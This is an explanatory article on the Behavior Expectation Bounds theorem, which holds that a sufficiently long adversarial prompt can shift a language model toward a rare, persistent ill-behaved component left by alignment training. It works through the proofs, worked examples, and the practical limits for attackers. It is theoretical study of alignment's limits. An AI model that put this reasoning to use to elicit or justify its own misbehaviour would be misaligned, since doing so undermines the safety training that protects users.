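# Behavior Expectation Bounds: can a long enough prompt bring out any behavior a language model has not fully lost?

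## Language models as probability distributions, and the claim about them

Behavior Expectation Bounds (BEB) is a mathematical framework for determining when a prompt can make a language model misbehave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and used it to prove a theorem. If a model's distribution over text contains an ill-behaved component, a part that keeps producing some unwanted behavior, and text from that component looks different enough from the rest, then some prompt makes the whole model act like that component, however small its share. The prompt need not be enormous, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of how rare the component is.

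The theorem matters for alignment, which here means tuning a model to show wanted behaviors and avoid unwanted ones. Developers align chat models mostly by training them further after they have learned from a very large body of text. If the theorem describes real systems and this further training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, anyone who can write the right prompt can still bring the behavior out.

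### Text, prompts and training

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over strings: every finite piece of text has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The software computes the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given all the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook, notes that most technical papers write down only this product and assume that it defines a proper distribution over finite strings. BEB relies on this step from next-token probabilities to a distribution over strings because its proofs compare the probabilities of whole passages.

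The probability of an answer given a prompt is the probability that a text begins with the prompt followed by the answer, divided by the probability that it begins with the prompt. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls this the conditional prefix probability. If one text in a million begins with a certain question, and one in ten million begins with that question followed by a refusal, the model refuses that question one time in ten. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. It conditions the distribution, restricting it to texts that begin with the prompt. Text that is very rare overall can therefore be the usual continuation of a rare prompt.

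Alignment training changes the distribution itself. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists several common methods, among them reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this method amounts to reweighting the original distribution by a reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the ideal end point as a formula:

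new probability of x = (1/Z) · old probability of x · exp(r(x)/τ)

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, τ is a "temperature" that sets how strongly reward counts, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If one text earns a reward 10τ lower than another, training makes the first about 22,000 times rarer relative to the second. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the ideal trained model can still write anything the original model could. Real training only approximates this end point, and the formula doesn't show what any particular chat model can still write. But it explains why a theorem about very small probabilities would worry people who work on alignment.

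### Scoring behavior

BEB measures how badly a model is behaving with a behavior score, B, which rates a sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one chosen behavior. For politeness, Wolf and colleagues give "I don't care what you want" as a negative example and "For your safety, please avoid lighting fires near explosive materials" as a positive one. Each behavior has its own scale, so a sentence like "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking" can rate as polite but very unhelpful.

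The behavior expectation is the average of B over what the model says next. If 95% of a model's sentences score +1 and the other 5% score −1, the expectation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The expectation depends on the prompt, because the prompt changes the distribution of answers. Alignment training raises the expectation without a prompt, and an attacker looks for a prompt that lowers it toward −1.

Because the expectation is an average, a model that is always fairly polite and one that is vile once in twenty sentences can both have an expectation of 0.90, though the second should interest an attacker more. The framework also assumes that every sentence has a true score. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is messier in practice because some behaviors are hard to define, some sentences are ambiguous, and some misbehavior shows up only over a long answer, whereas their results concern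 the next sentence.

### Two coins

The only other tool needed is Bayes' rule, which is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An example with two kinds of coin is enough to show how it works.

A bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine are fair, and one is a trick coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The distribution over sequences of heads and tails is then 1% of the trick coin's distribution plus 99% of the fair coin's. A weighted sum of distributions like this is called a mixture. The 1% is the trick coin's prior weight, the probability before any toss that it was the coin drawn.

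Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in log-odds, where zero means the two possibilities are equally likely. The odds on the trick coin start at 1 to 99, so the log-odds start at the natural logarithm of 1/99, which is −4.60. Each toss adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result with the trick coin divided by its probability with a fair one. Heads adds log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and tails adds log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so one tail cancels nearly three heads.

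| Heads so far (no tails) | Log-odds of trick coin | Probability of trick coin | Probability that next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | −2.24 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | +0.11 | 53% | 71% |
| 12 | +2.46 | 92% | 87% |

The third column gives the trick coin's posterior weight, which is its share after accounting for the tosses. The last column matters most for language models. It shows the correct forecast for the next toss moving from the fair coin's 50% most of the way to the trick coin's 90%, even though the coin itself has not changed.

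Twelve heads in a row is lucky even for the trick coin. On average, a toss of the trick coin adds 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 to the log-odds. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trick coin from the fair one. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the mean log-likelihood ratio between them, taken over results from the first, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the two distributions matters, since a toss of the fair coin gives, on average, 0.51 nats of evidence against the trick coin.

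At 0.37 nats per toss, it takes about 12.5 tosses of the trick coin to make up the initial deficit of 4.60. In a bag of 10,000, the trick coin is a hundred times rarer, but the deficit only doubles, to 9.21, and takes about 25 tosses to make up. In a bag of a million, it takes about 37.5. The theorem has a logarithm in it because the evidence from successive tosses multiplies, so the number of tosses needed grows only with the logarithm of the coin's rarity, and a modest number can overcome a tiny prior.

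To get from coins to text, replace the unseen coin with an unseen source of text and the tosses with sentences. In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues describe a model's training data as a mixture of sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia, some of which contain bad behavior. Putting the worse sources in one group and the better ones in another gives the form that BEB uses:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

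P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the prior weight of P₋. After a prompt s, the log-odds on P₋ are

log(α/(1 − α)) + log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)),

which is the coin calculation again. A prompt counts in favor of the bad component when it is "more typical" of that component than of the good one, as the researchers put it in a short announcement, *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023).

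Shifting weight to the bad component lowers the model's average behavior. Suppose the bad component has an expectation of −0.8 and the good one +0.9, and, for simplicity, that the prompt changes neither number. With 1% of the weight on the bad component, the model as a whole averages 0.88 and looks well aligned. With 92% of the weight there, as after twelve heads, it averages −0.66.

### Prompts as evidence

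The idea that a prompt works as evidence about a hidden source predates BEB. It came from an attempt to explain in-context learning, which is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues defined the term in their 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3. For example, when a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples.

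Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a reason for this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret the phenomenon in Bayesian terms. They assumed that each training document comes from a hidden "concept", such as the format of a Wikipedia biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. Good prediction then depends on inferring the concept behind the text so far. A list of names and nationalities is still evidence for the biography format, even though a real biography of Einstein would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples goes to infinity, provided that each example gives more information about the concept (measured by KL divergence) than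 the odd format obscures.

Their experiments used a small artificial dataset built from such hidden concepts. Transformers and LSTMs, an older and quite different kind of neural network, both acquired in-context learning from it, and the hidden concepts were crucial to the effect. This is decent evidence that this kind of training data can produce in-context learning, but much weaker evidence that a large commercial model trained on messy internet text works the same way inside.

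The step from there to BEB is short. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) dropped the requirement of infinitely many examples and allowed a much wider class of mixtures. Their central lemma is about the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong task to its probability under the right one. Under their assumptions, this ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and faster when the KL divergence between the tasks is larger. Every task must have a prior weight above some positive minimum, but the number of examples needed depends on that minimum only through its logarithm. Because the lemma holds even when the answers in the examples are randomly scrambled, they concluded that in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than of learning one.

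All three also co-wrote the BEB preprint, which appeared about a month later, and Wolf and colleagues say that their proof follows this earlier framework. In effect, they replaced the task with a bad behavior. If a few examples can get a model to translate or do arithmetic, the same mechanism would let a few ill-behaved sentences get it to produce ill-behaved text.

### The claim

The preprint, dated 21 April 2023, is by Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and Amnon Shashua of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yoav Levine of AI21 Labs. Wolf and colleagues write in the abstract that for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the ...", where "finite" means greater than zero, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that rises with the length of the prompt. They conclude that an alignment process which weakens a behavior without removing it is not safe against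 adversarial prompts. In the introduction they put the result more bluntly and informally, saying that some prompt brings out the negative behavior with probability 1.

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, with Oshri Avnery as a fifth author. By then, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) had qualified the claim in the abstract with the phrase "within the limits of this framework".

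The qualification is needed because the abstract refers to any *behavior* with nonzero probability, while the theorem covers a *component* with nonzero weight that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before. A fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, but a run of heads doesn't make heads more likely on the next flip. A run of heads had that effect only when the bag also held a trick coin.

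## The main theorem and its proof

The proof is short and repeats the trick-coin calculation with sentences in place of tosses. Most of the substance is in three definitions, which specify how bad the ill-behaved component must be and how different its text must look. Below, B_P(s) is the model's behavior expectation after the prompt s.

### What the theorem assumes

Definition 1 fixes what counts as a successful attack. Let γ be a negative number no lower than −1. A model with distribution P is γ-prompt-misalignable for a behavior B if, for every ε > 0, there is a prompt s with

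B_P(s) < γ + ε.

In words, however small a shortfall ε the attacker will accept, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is the badness level. If γ is −0.8 and ε is 0.1, the attacker needs a prompt after which the next sentence scores below −0.7 on average. A smaller ε may require a different and longer prompt. The definition allows prompts of any length, and only the theorem shows that a short one is enough.

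Definition 2 concerns how different the two components are. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, for every n ≥ 0,

E[ KL( P₋(· | s₁…sₙ) ‖ P₊(· | s₁…sₙ) ) ] > β,

where E is the average over n-sentence texts s₁…sₙ from P₋. To unpack this, let the bad component write n sentences. Its next sentence will give some amount of evidence for P₋ over P₊, and on average that amount must exceed β nats, however long the text already is. The case n = 0 covers the first sentence. (The preprint prints n > 0, but the proof uses n = 0 as well, and the published version corrects this.) The trick coin meets the condition for any β up to about 0.36, because each of its tosses gives 0.37 nats on average regardless of the earlier ones.

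The fixed minimum of β nats per sentence lets Wolf and colleagues state a finite prompt length, whereas the result of Xie and colleagues on in-context learning needed infinitely many examples.

Definition 5 puts the parts together. A behavior B is α,β,γ-negatively-distinguishable in P if

- P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ with α > 0,
- P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊, and
- sup B_{P₋}(s) ≤ γ, where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over all prompts s.

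The last line makes P₋ a persistent component, meaning that its next sentence must score γ or worse on average after any text, including a polite conversation, an appeal to stop, or a string that P₋ itself would almost never write. The proof needs this strong condition because the component must still behave badly after the attacker's prompt, which is one particular string that nobody knows in advance. The proof does not show that real models contain such a component.

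### The theorem and an example

Theorem 1 is then easy to state. If B is α,β,γ-negatively-distinguishable in P, then P is γ-prompt-misalignable for B, with a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

The bracket is an amount of evidence in nats, and dividing it by β gives the number of sentences. The first term, log 1/α, is the evidence needed to offset the bad component's rarity. The second, log 1/ε, is the further evidence needed to reduce the good component's share to almost zero. The log 4 is a constant from the algebra, about 1.39 nats.

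Suppose α is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. It would then take an average of 485 million whole texts sampled from the unprompted model to get one from the bad component. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.30 + 1.39)/5 = 4.74, so five sentences are enough. As in the earlier illustration, the bad component scores −0.8 and the good one +0.9 whatever the prompt, so the badness level γ is −0.8.

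These figures are for illustration. In this example, a prompt of one short paragraph brings out a behavior too rare for any feasible amount of ordinary testing to find.

### Evidence adds up sentence by sentence

The proof starts by finding a prompt that is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊. Lemma 3 guarantees one. If P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊, then for any small number ε′ there is a prompt s of (1/β) log(1/ε′) sentences with

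P₊(s)/P₋(s) ≤ ε′.

To see why, take a text of k sentences from P₋. Its probability under either component is a product of next-sentence probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio of the whole text is a sum with one term per sentence:

log P₋(s)/P₊(s) = Σᵢ log P₋(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁)/P₊(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁).

The average of each term over texts from P₋ is the quantity in Definition 2, which exceeds β. The average of the sum therefore exceeds kβ.

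Since the average of log(P₋/P₊) exceeds kβ, at least one text has a value above kβ. The proof uses such a text as the prompt. Its likelihood ratio P₊/P₋ is below e^(−kβ), which is at most ε′ when k is at least (1/β) log(1/ε′).

This argument does not require sentences to be independent of one another, because Definition 2 already conditions on everything written so far. Wies and colleagues, whose proof this one adapts, needed to assume that two strings on either side of a delimiter, such as a line break, are approximately independent within each task. They also assumed that every token has at least some minimum probability under every task, since a list of worked examples is unnatural text and might otherwise have probability zero. BEB does not need this second assumption either, because any text that P₋ produces has a positive probability under P₋.

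In the example, five sentences from P₋ give more than 25 nats on average, so some five-sentence prompt is at least e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. The lemma guarantees only the total. One sentence might contribute 12 nats and another 1, and the prompt could even include a sentence that is more probable under P₊, which would lower the total.

### The evidence sets the weights

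The next step turns the likelihood ratio into posterior weights. The model's distribution over whole strings is a mixture, so its distribution over the next sentence s′ after the prompt s is

P(s′ | s) = [αP₋(s)P₋(s′ | s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)P₊(s′ | s)] / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)].

This is again a mixture of the two components, but with new weights. The weight on the bad component, which Wolf and colleagues give in their equation 10, is

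w₋(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s)),

and the good component has the rest, w₊(s) = 1 − w₋(s). The prompt affects the weights only through the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s). Two prompts with the same ratio move the balance equally far, even if one is a paragraph of abuse and the other is a string that no person would write.

The argument depends on the mixture being over whole strings. If the model instead chose a component afresh for every sentence, using P₋ with probability α each time, it would write bad sentences just as often when unprompted. But earlier sentences would carry no information about which component comes next, so w₋ would stay at α. This would be like returning the coin to the bag and drawing again after every toss, instead of tossing the same coin repeatedly.

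The table follows the example through, on the assumption that each sentence of the prompt supplies exactly 5 nats.

| Sentences in prompt | Odds, bad to good | Weight of bad component | Behavior expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 485 million | 0.0000002% | +0.90 |
| 1 | 1 to 3.3 million | 0.00003% | +0.90 |
| 2 | 1 to 22,000 | 0.005% | +0.90 |
| 3 | 1 to 148 | 0.67% | +0.89 |
| 4 | even | 50% | +0.05 |
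| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | −0.79 |

Every sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, but the behavior expectation hardly moves over the first three sentences. The next two take it from +0.89 to −0.79. A tester who plotted the average scores for prompts of one, two and three sentences would see an almost flat line and have little reason to expect the drop that follows. The tipping point is at log(1/α)/β sentences, which is four here.

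Rarity is a weak defense in this setting. If the bad component were a billion times rarer, its prior weight would be about 2 in a billion billion, and the attacker would need another log(10⁹) = 20.7 nats. At 5 nats a sentence, this raises the total from 4.74 to 8.88, so the attacker needs nine sentences instead of five. Requiring a closer match by cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 4.6 nats, or a little under one sentence.

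### Behavior follows the dominant component

It remains to show that a model with nearly all its weight on P₋ behaves nearly as badly as P₋. This sounds obvious, and for the average score it is. But the two distributions can still differ a great deal on individual sentences, and Lemma 1 shows how much. Write r for the good component's remaining odds after the prompt:

r = ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s).

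Lemma 1 bounds the relative error in the probability of any next sentence s′ that P₋ could write:

| P(s′ | s)/P₋(s′ | s) − 1 | ≤ r · max{ P₊(s′ | s)/P₋(s′ | s), 1 }.

The proof bounds P(s′ | s) on both sides by dropping terms from the formula above. Dropping the P₊ term from the numerator gives the lower bound P₋(s′ | s)/(1 + r), which is at least (1 − r) · P₋(s′ | s). Dropping the P₊ term from the denominator gives the upper bound P₋(s′ | s) + r · P₊(s′ | s). Dividing through by P₋(s′ | s) gives the lemma.

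The maximum on the right-hand side accounts for sentences to which the good component gives much higher probability than the bad one does. Suppose that after the five-sentence prompt, P₋ would refuse to continue once in a million times and P₊ half the time. The good component still has 0.67% of the weight, so the model refuses about once in 300 times. That is over 3,000 times as often as P₋ does, although the model otherwise behaves almost exactly like P₋.

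Such sentences can't do much to the average, because they are rare in absolute terms. Lemma 2 makes this exact:

| B_P(s) − B_{P₋}(s) | ≤ 2r.

The difference between the two averages is the sum, over all possible next sentences, of each sentence's score times the difference between its two probabilities. No score is larger than 1 in absolute value, so the difference between the averages is at most the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By Lemma 1, each absolute difference is at most r times the larger of P₊(s′ | s) and P₋(s′ | s), and so at most r times their sum. Each component's probabilities add up to 1 over all sentences, so the difference between the averages is at most 2r.

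The posterior weights give the same bound more directly. The model's expectation is w₋B_{P₋}(s) + w₊B_{P₊}(s), so it differs from the bad component's expectation by w₊ times the gap between the two components' expectations. That gap is at most 2, since scores run from −1 to +1, and w₊ is less than r, so the difference is less than 2r. In the example, r is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 after five sentences. The bound in Lemma 2 is therefore about 0.0135, and the actual difference is 0.0114.

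The proof of Theorem 1 ends by applying Lemma 3 with ε′ just under αε/4. The prompt length in the theorem comes from this step, because log(4/(αε)) = log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4. Lemma 2 then shows that the model is within ε of the bad component after the same prompt. The bad component scores γ or lower after every prompt, so B_P(s) < γ + ε, as Definition 1 requires.

In the example, the target for P₊/P₋ is about 5 in 100 billion, and five sentences bring the ratio down to 1.4 in 100 billion. The target αε/4 is slightly smaller than necessary, since it brings the model within ε/2 of P₋ when ε would do. The proof still works with log 2 in place of log 4, and the example then needs 4.60 sentences instead of 4.74. Wolf and colleagues leave the constant out in their slides.

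### The same result from another direction

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion through the same mechanism as in Theorem 1, though they study when a prompt can adapt a model to a new task rather than when it can make a model misbehave. They treat a trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. They argue that if the target is a single task with positive prior weight, some sequence of ordinary tokens concentrates the posterior on it closely enough for near-optimal prediction. They give a proof sketch but no formula for the length of the sequence.

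They also describe two kinds of target that a prompt may not be able to reach. One is a task with no prior weight that calls for behavior unlike anything in the training mixture. The other is a blend of tasks. They trained small networks on sequences from coins of every possible bias, then tried to prompt them into predicting a source that is a 20%-heads coin half the time and an 80%-heads coin the other half. This failed even when the prompt could consist of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. An ideal predictor would fail because more evidence narrows its posterior toward a single bias, while the target requires the posterior to stay split between two.

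This second limit clarifies Theorem 1. P₋ is usually a group of sources, some rude, say, and some dishonest. A long prompt shifts weight toward P₋ and also among the sources inside it. The model therefore ends up close to what P₋ would write *after that prompt*, which may be a small part of what P₋ can write. For this reason, Lemma 2 compares the two distributions after the same prompt, and the supremum in Definition 5 ensures that the part the prompt selects is also bad.

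### Do most prompts from the bad component work?

Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one working prompt exists. It does not establish whether an attacker who could sample text from P₋ would need many attempts to find one, because individual texts can differ greatly from the average of 5 nats a sentence.

Suppose half of the bad component's texts are blatant and give 9 nats a sentence, while the other half are subtle and give 1. The average is still 5. A blatant prompt of five sentences gives 45 nats, far more than the 23.7 the theorem requires. A subtle prompt of the same length gives 5 nats, which leaves the odds on the bad component at 1 to 3.3 million, so half of the sampled prompts fail.

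Theorem 5 rules this out with an extra condition on the variance. Wolf and colleagues call P₋ σ-similar to P₊ if, for n further sentences from P₋ after any text s₀,

Var[ log P₋(s₁…sₙ | s₀)/P₊(s₁…sₙ | s₀) ] < nσ².

The condition was suggested by the case of independent sentences, where the variance of the total grows in proportion to n. Under the condition, the typical deviation from the mean is at most σ√n, while the mean grows at least as fast as βn, so chance matters less as prompts get longer. The half-blatant, half-subtle component violates the condition because its deviation is about 4n nats, which grows as fast as the mean.

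With the condition in place, take a prompt from P₋ with more than

max{ (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4), 4σ²/(β²δ) } sentences.

Then B_P(s) < γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, given only its variance. By this inequality, a prompt of n sentences supplies at least n(β − σ/√(nδ)) nats with probability at least 1 − δ. The second entry in the maximum keeps the subtracted term below β/2, which leaves an average of at least β/2 nats per sentence. To compensate for this lower rate, the first entry is twice the length in Theorem 1.

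Suppose σ is 2.5 in the running example and the attacker wants a 90% success rate, so δ is 0.1. The first entry is 9.5 and the second is 10, so a sampled prompt of 11 sentences is enough. For a 99% success rate, the second entry rises to 100.

That jump probably comes more from the proof than from the prompts, because Cantelli's inequality has to allow for the worst distribution with a given variance. An 11-sentence prompt supplies 55 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, and it needs 23.7. If the totals followed a bell curve, fewer than one prompt in 10,000 would fall short. In the corresponding lemma of Wies and colleagues, the number of examples needed depends on δ only through log 1/δ, which grows far more slowly than 1/δ as δ shrinks. Their approximate independence assumption lets them use stronger inequalities. BEB drops that assumption, so its bound depends more heavily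 on δ.

### What the result does not give an attacker

The proof obtains the prompt by sampling text from P₋, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that no one has access to P₋ in practice. Sampling from the model itself is no substitute, because in the example only one text in 485 million would come from the bad component. An attacker at a chat window also can't compute P₋(s)/P₊(s) to check a candidate prompt, because they see only the combined model's answers.

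Wolf and colleagues reply that the source of the prompt doesn't matter. By equation 10, any text s works if P₋(s)/P₊(s) is much larger than (1 − α)/α, and in their experiments they draw prompts from a separate model they trained to behave badly. This is a fair answer for someone who can build a good enough imitation of P₋, but the theorem itself proves only that such a prompt exists and doesn't bound the work of finding it.

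Evidence from much simpler systems suggests that finding good prompts can be hard even with exhaustive search. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, trained small networks on sequences of zeros and ones and searched every possible prompt up to a set length. They still could not reliably identify the best one from a finite sample of the target task. The best prompt also depended on the mixture of sources in the training data, which outsiders usually don't know.

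The same experiments show why the length in Theorem 1 is only an upper bound. In one of them, the training data came from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the aim was to make the predictor behave like the 70% coin. The best prompt was all heads, which worked better than a typical sample from that coin, with seven heads in every ten tosses. As with the trick coin, each head adds log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 nats of evidence for the 70% coin and each tail subtracts 0.98, so a typical sample gains an average of 0.58 nats per toss, less than half as much as an all-heads prompt. A prompt chosen for its evidence can therefore be less than half as long as one sampled from the target, even though the target would rarely produce it.

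Theorem 1 uses only the average, so in the example it guarantees that some five-sentence prompt can succeed. A shorter prompt, even a single sentence, might also work. The theorem therefore does not show that capping prompts at four sentences would make the model safe.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the score of the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues suggest using paragraphs as the unit instead, which would change the values of α and β but not the argument. The mixture also applies to later sentences without changing the unit. The posterior weights apply to the whole continuation, and Definition 5 holds after any text, so each later sentence of the answer also averages below γ + ε. But B still rates the sentences one at a time. A set of dangerous instructions may consist of steps that each look harmless, and a series of hostile sentences may contain nothing anyone could use. To cover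 those cases, B would have to score the whole answer, and P₋ would have to meet the conditions of Definition 5 under that score.

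## What "nonzero probability" has to mean

Theorem 1 requires a component with positive weight, not just a behavior with nonzero probability. People also use "nonzero probability" for claims that have little to do with the theorem.

The weakest such claim is that every string has a nonzero probability. A standard language model computes a score for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. Exponentials are never zero, so any string could appear, though the chance can be tiny. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of one in a million each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Some services discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some strings impossible.

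A more useful claim is that a rare answer will turn up if someone asks often enough. If an answer has a one in a thousand chance of appearing, 3,000 tries have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. *Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical analysis of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), counts a prompt as a jailbreak once the chance of a harmful answer passes a small threshold. If that threshold is one in a thousand, a prompt that just passes it gives about one harmful answer per thousand calls. The paper's theorem that jailbreaks are unavoidable therefore covers prompts that usually get a safe answer.

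Theorem 1 is about a single prompt after which the next sentence is bad on average, within any chosen ε of the badness level γ. Neither of the weaker claims implies that such a prompt exists.

### A model that ignores its prompt

A model could ignore all earlier text and, at every position, write a bad sentence (score −1) with probability 1% and a good one (score +1) otherwise. The probability of a bad sentence is never zero, and the model would eventually write one. But its behavior expectation would be +0.98 after every prompt, so no prompt would misalign it. Taken literally, the abstract's claim about "any behavior" is false for this model.

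The model does not contradict the theorem, because it has no component that satisfies Definition 5. The obvious candidate for P₋ is the set of texts that open with a bad sentence. This component has a non-negligible weight of 1%, and a prompt that begins with a bad sentence raises its posterior weight to 100%, because no text in P₊ begins that way. But the attacker gains nothing, because after its first sentence the component behaves exactly like the whole model and scores +0.98.

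Another candidate is the set of texts in which every sentence is bad. This component does keep behaving badly, but it is extremely rare. Suppose the model's context, the most text it can handle at once, is 1,000 sentences. (Wolf and colleagues note that their framework also works with strings of limited length.) The all-bad component then has a weight of 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Each bad sentence in the prompt gives log 100 = 4.61 nats of evidence for it, so with ε = 0.1 the formula in Theorem 1 gives

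(1,000 × 4.61 + 2.30 + 1.39)/4.61 = 1,000.8 sentences.

The guaranteed prompt is too long for the context. This is true for any probability p and any context length N, because the all-bad component starts with weight p^N and each bad sentence in the prompt cancels only one factor of p. With p = 1% and N = 1,000, the component's posterior weight after 999 bad sentences is still only 1%, the same as the model's usual chance of writing a bad sentence.

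### Staying bad

The model that ignores its context produces a long run of bad sentences only if it makes an unlikely draw at every sentence, whereas with a persistent component, one unlikely draw is enough for the whole run.

Let Rₙ be the probability that the first n sentences are all bad. If the model contains a component of weight α that writes only bad sentences, Rₙ is at least α for every n. But Rₙ is also a product of n factors, each the chance that the next sentence is bad given that all the earlier ones were. For large n, the product can stay above a fixed number only if some of these factors are close to 1.

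Take α = e⁻²⁰, as in the earlier example, and n = 390. If all 390 factors were below e^(−20/390) ≈ 0.95, their product would be below e⁻²⁰. So at least one factor is 0.95 or more, and some prompt of at most 389 bad sentences gives the next sentence at least a 95% chance of being bad. The behavior expectation is then −0.90 or lower. This argument gives a version of the theorem without KL divergence or P₊.

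Conversely, if Rₙ levels off at a positive value, the texts that are bad throughout form a component with that weight. The abstract's claim is therefore correct for this simple kind of behavior if "nonzero probability" means the probability of behaving badly *forever*, not just once.

Persistence is sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. For example, a model might switch between a good state, in which it writes only good sentences, and a bad state, in which it writes only bad ones. It enters the bad state about once in 2,000 good sentences and has a 5% chance of leaving it after each bad sentence, so about 1% of its sentences are bad in the long run. Every bad spell ends, so no component of positive weight stays bad forever. Yet a single bad sentence shows that the model is in its bad state, so the next sentence has a 95% chance of being bad too.

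The table compares this model with the one that ignores its context and with a true mixture, in which 1% of texts are entirely bad and the rest entirely good. All three write a bad first sentence 1% of the time.

| Model | Probability of 100 bad sentences in a row | Chance that the next one is bad | Behavior expectation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its context | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% | +0.98 |
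| Switches between states | 1 in 16,000 | 95% | −0.90 |
| Contains a persistent component | 1 in 100 | 100% | −1.00 |

A tester who measured only how often the unprompted model misbehaves in its first sentence would get the same figure for all three.

### A bound that needs only positive weight

The argument about runs assumes that the bad component produces only bad sentences. A more general derivation, separate from the proof by Wolf and colleagues, covers any persistent component and also doesn't require distinguishability.

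It starts from the mixture formula. Since P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ and no probability is negative, every text x satisfies

P(x) ≥ αP₋(x), and so log P₋(x)/P(x) ≤ log 1/α.

Averaging over texts of n sentences from P₋ gives the KL divergence of P₋ from the whole model over n sentences. As in Lemma 3, this splits into one term per sentence:

Σᵢ E[ KL( P₋(· | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ‖ P(· | s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ) ] ≤ log 1/α, with i running from 1 to n.

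The right-hand side doesn't depend on n. If α is e⁻²⁰, the model's forecasts of text from the bad component can fall short of that component's own forecasts by at most 20 nats in total, even over a million sentences, so most of the individual terms must be tiny.

Pinsker's inequality converts a small KL divergence into similar behavior. According to this inequality, the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL). Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the two behavior expectations differ by no more than that sum. Over n sentences, at least one term is log(1/α)/n or less, and hence some text s of fewer than n sentences satisfies

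| B_P(s) − B_{P₋}(s) | ≤ √(2 log(1/α)/n).

The right-hand side is below ε once n exceeds 2 log(1/α)/ε². A persistent component scores γ or worse after any text, so B_P(s) < γ + ε. Some prompt of at most

2 log(1/α)/ε² sentences

therefore misaligns the model.

In the running example this is 2 × 20/0.01 = 4,000 sentences, compared with five in Theorem 1. The β of 5 nats per sentence accounts for the difference. Making the component a billion times rarer raises the figure only to about 8,100, because the length still grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

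The two components don't need to be distinguishable for a prompt that brings out the bad behavior to exist, because they can be hard to tell apart only where they write similar text. If P₊ writes much the same sentences as P₋ after some prompt, the whole model does too, and it is already behaving badly. If P₊ writes different sentences, the next sentence from P₋ is strong evidence that the text comes from P₋.

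The result also shows that no other way of dividing up the context-ignoring model would produce a persistent component of positive weight. Such a component would guarantee a misaligning prompt, and the model has no such prompt.

### The same bound in the theory of prediction

The inequality is much older than language models and comes from the study of forecasters that average the predictions of many hypotheses, weighting each by its prior probability. It helps answer how long such a forecaster takes to predict as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start, provided that hypothesis is among those averaged. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) credits Ray Solomonoff with the main result, from 1978, that the forecasts converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever the true distribution is computable.

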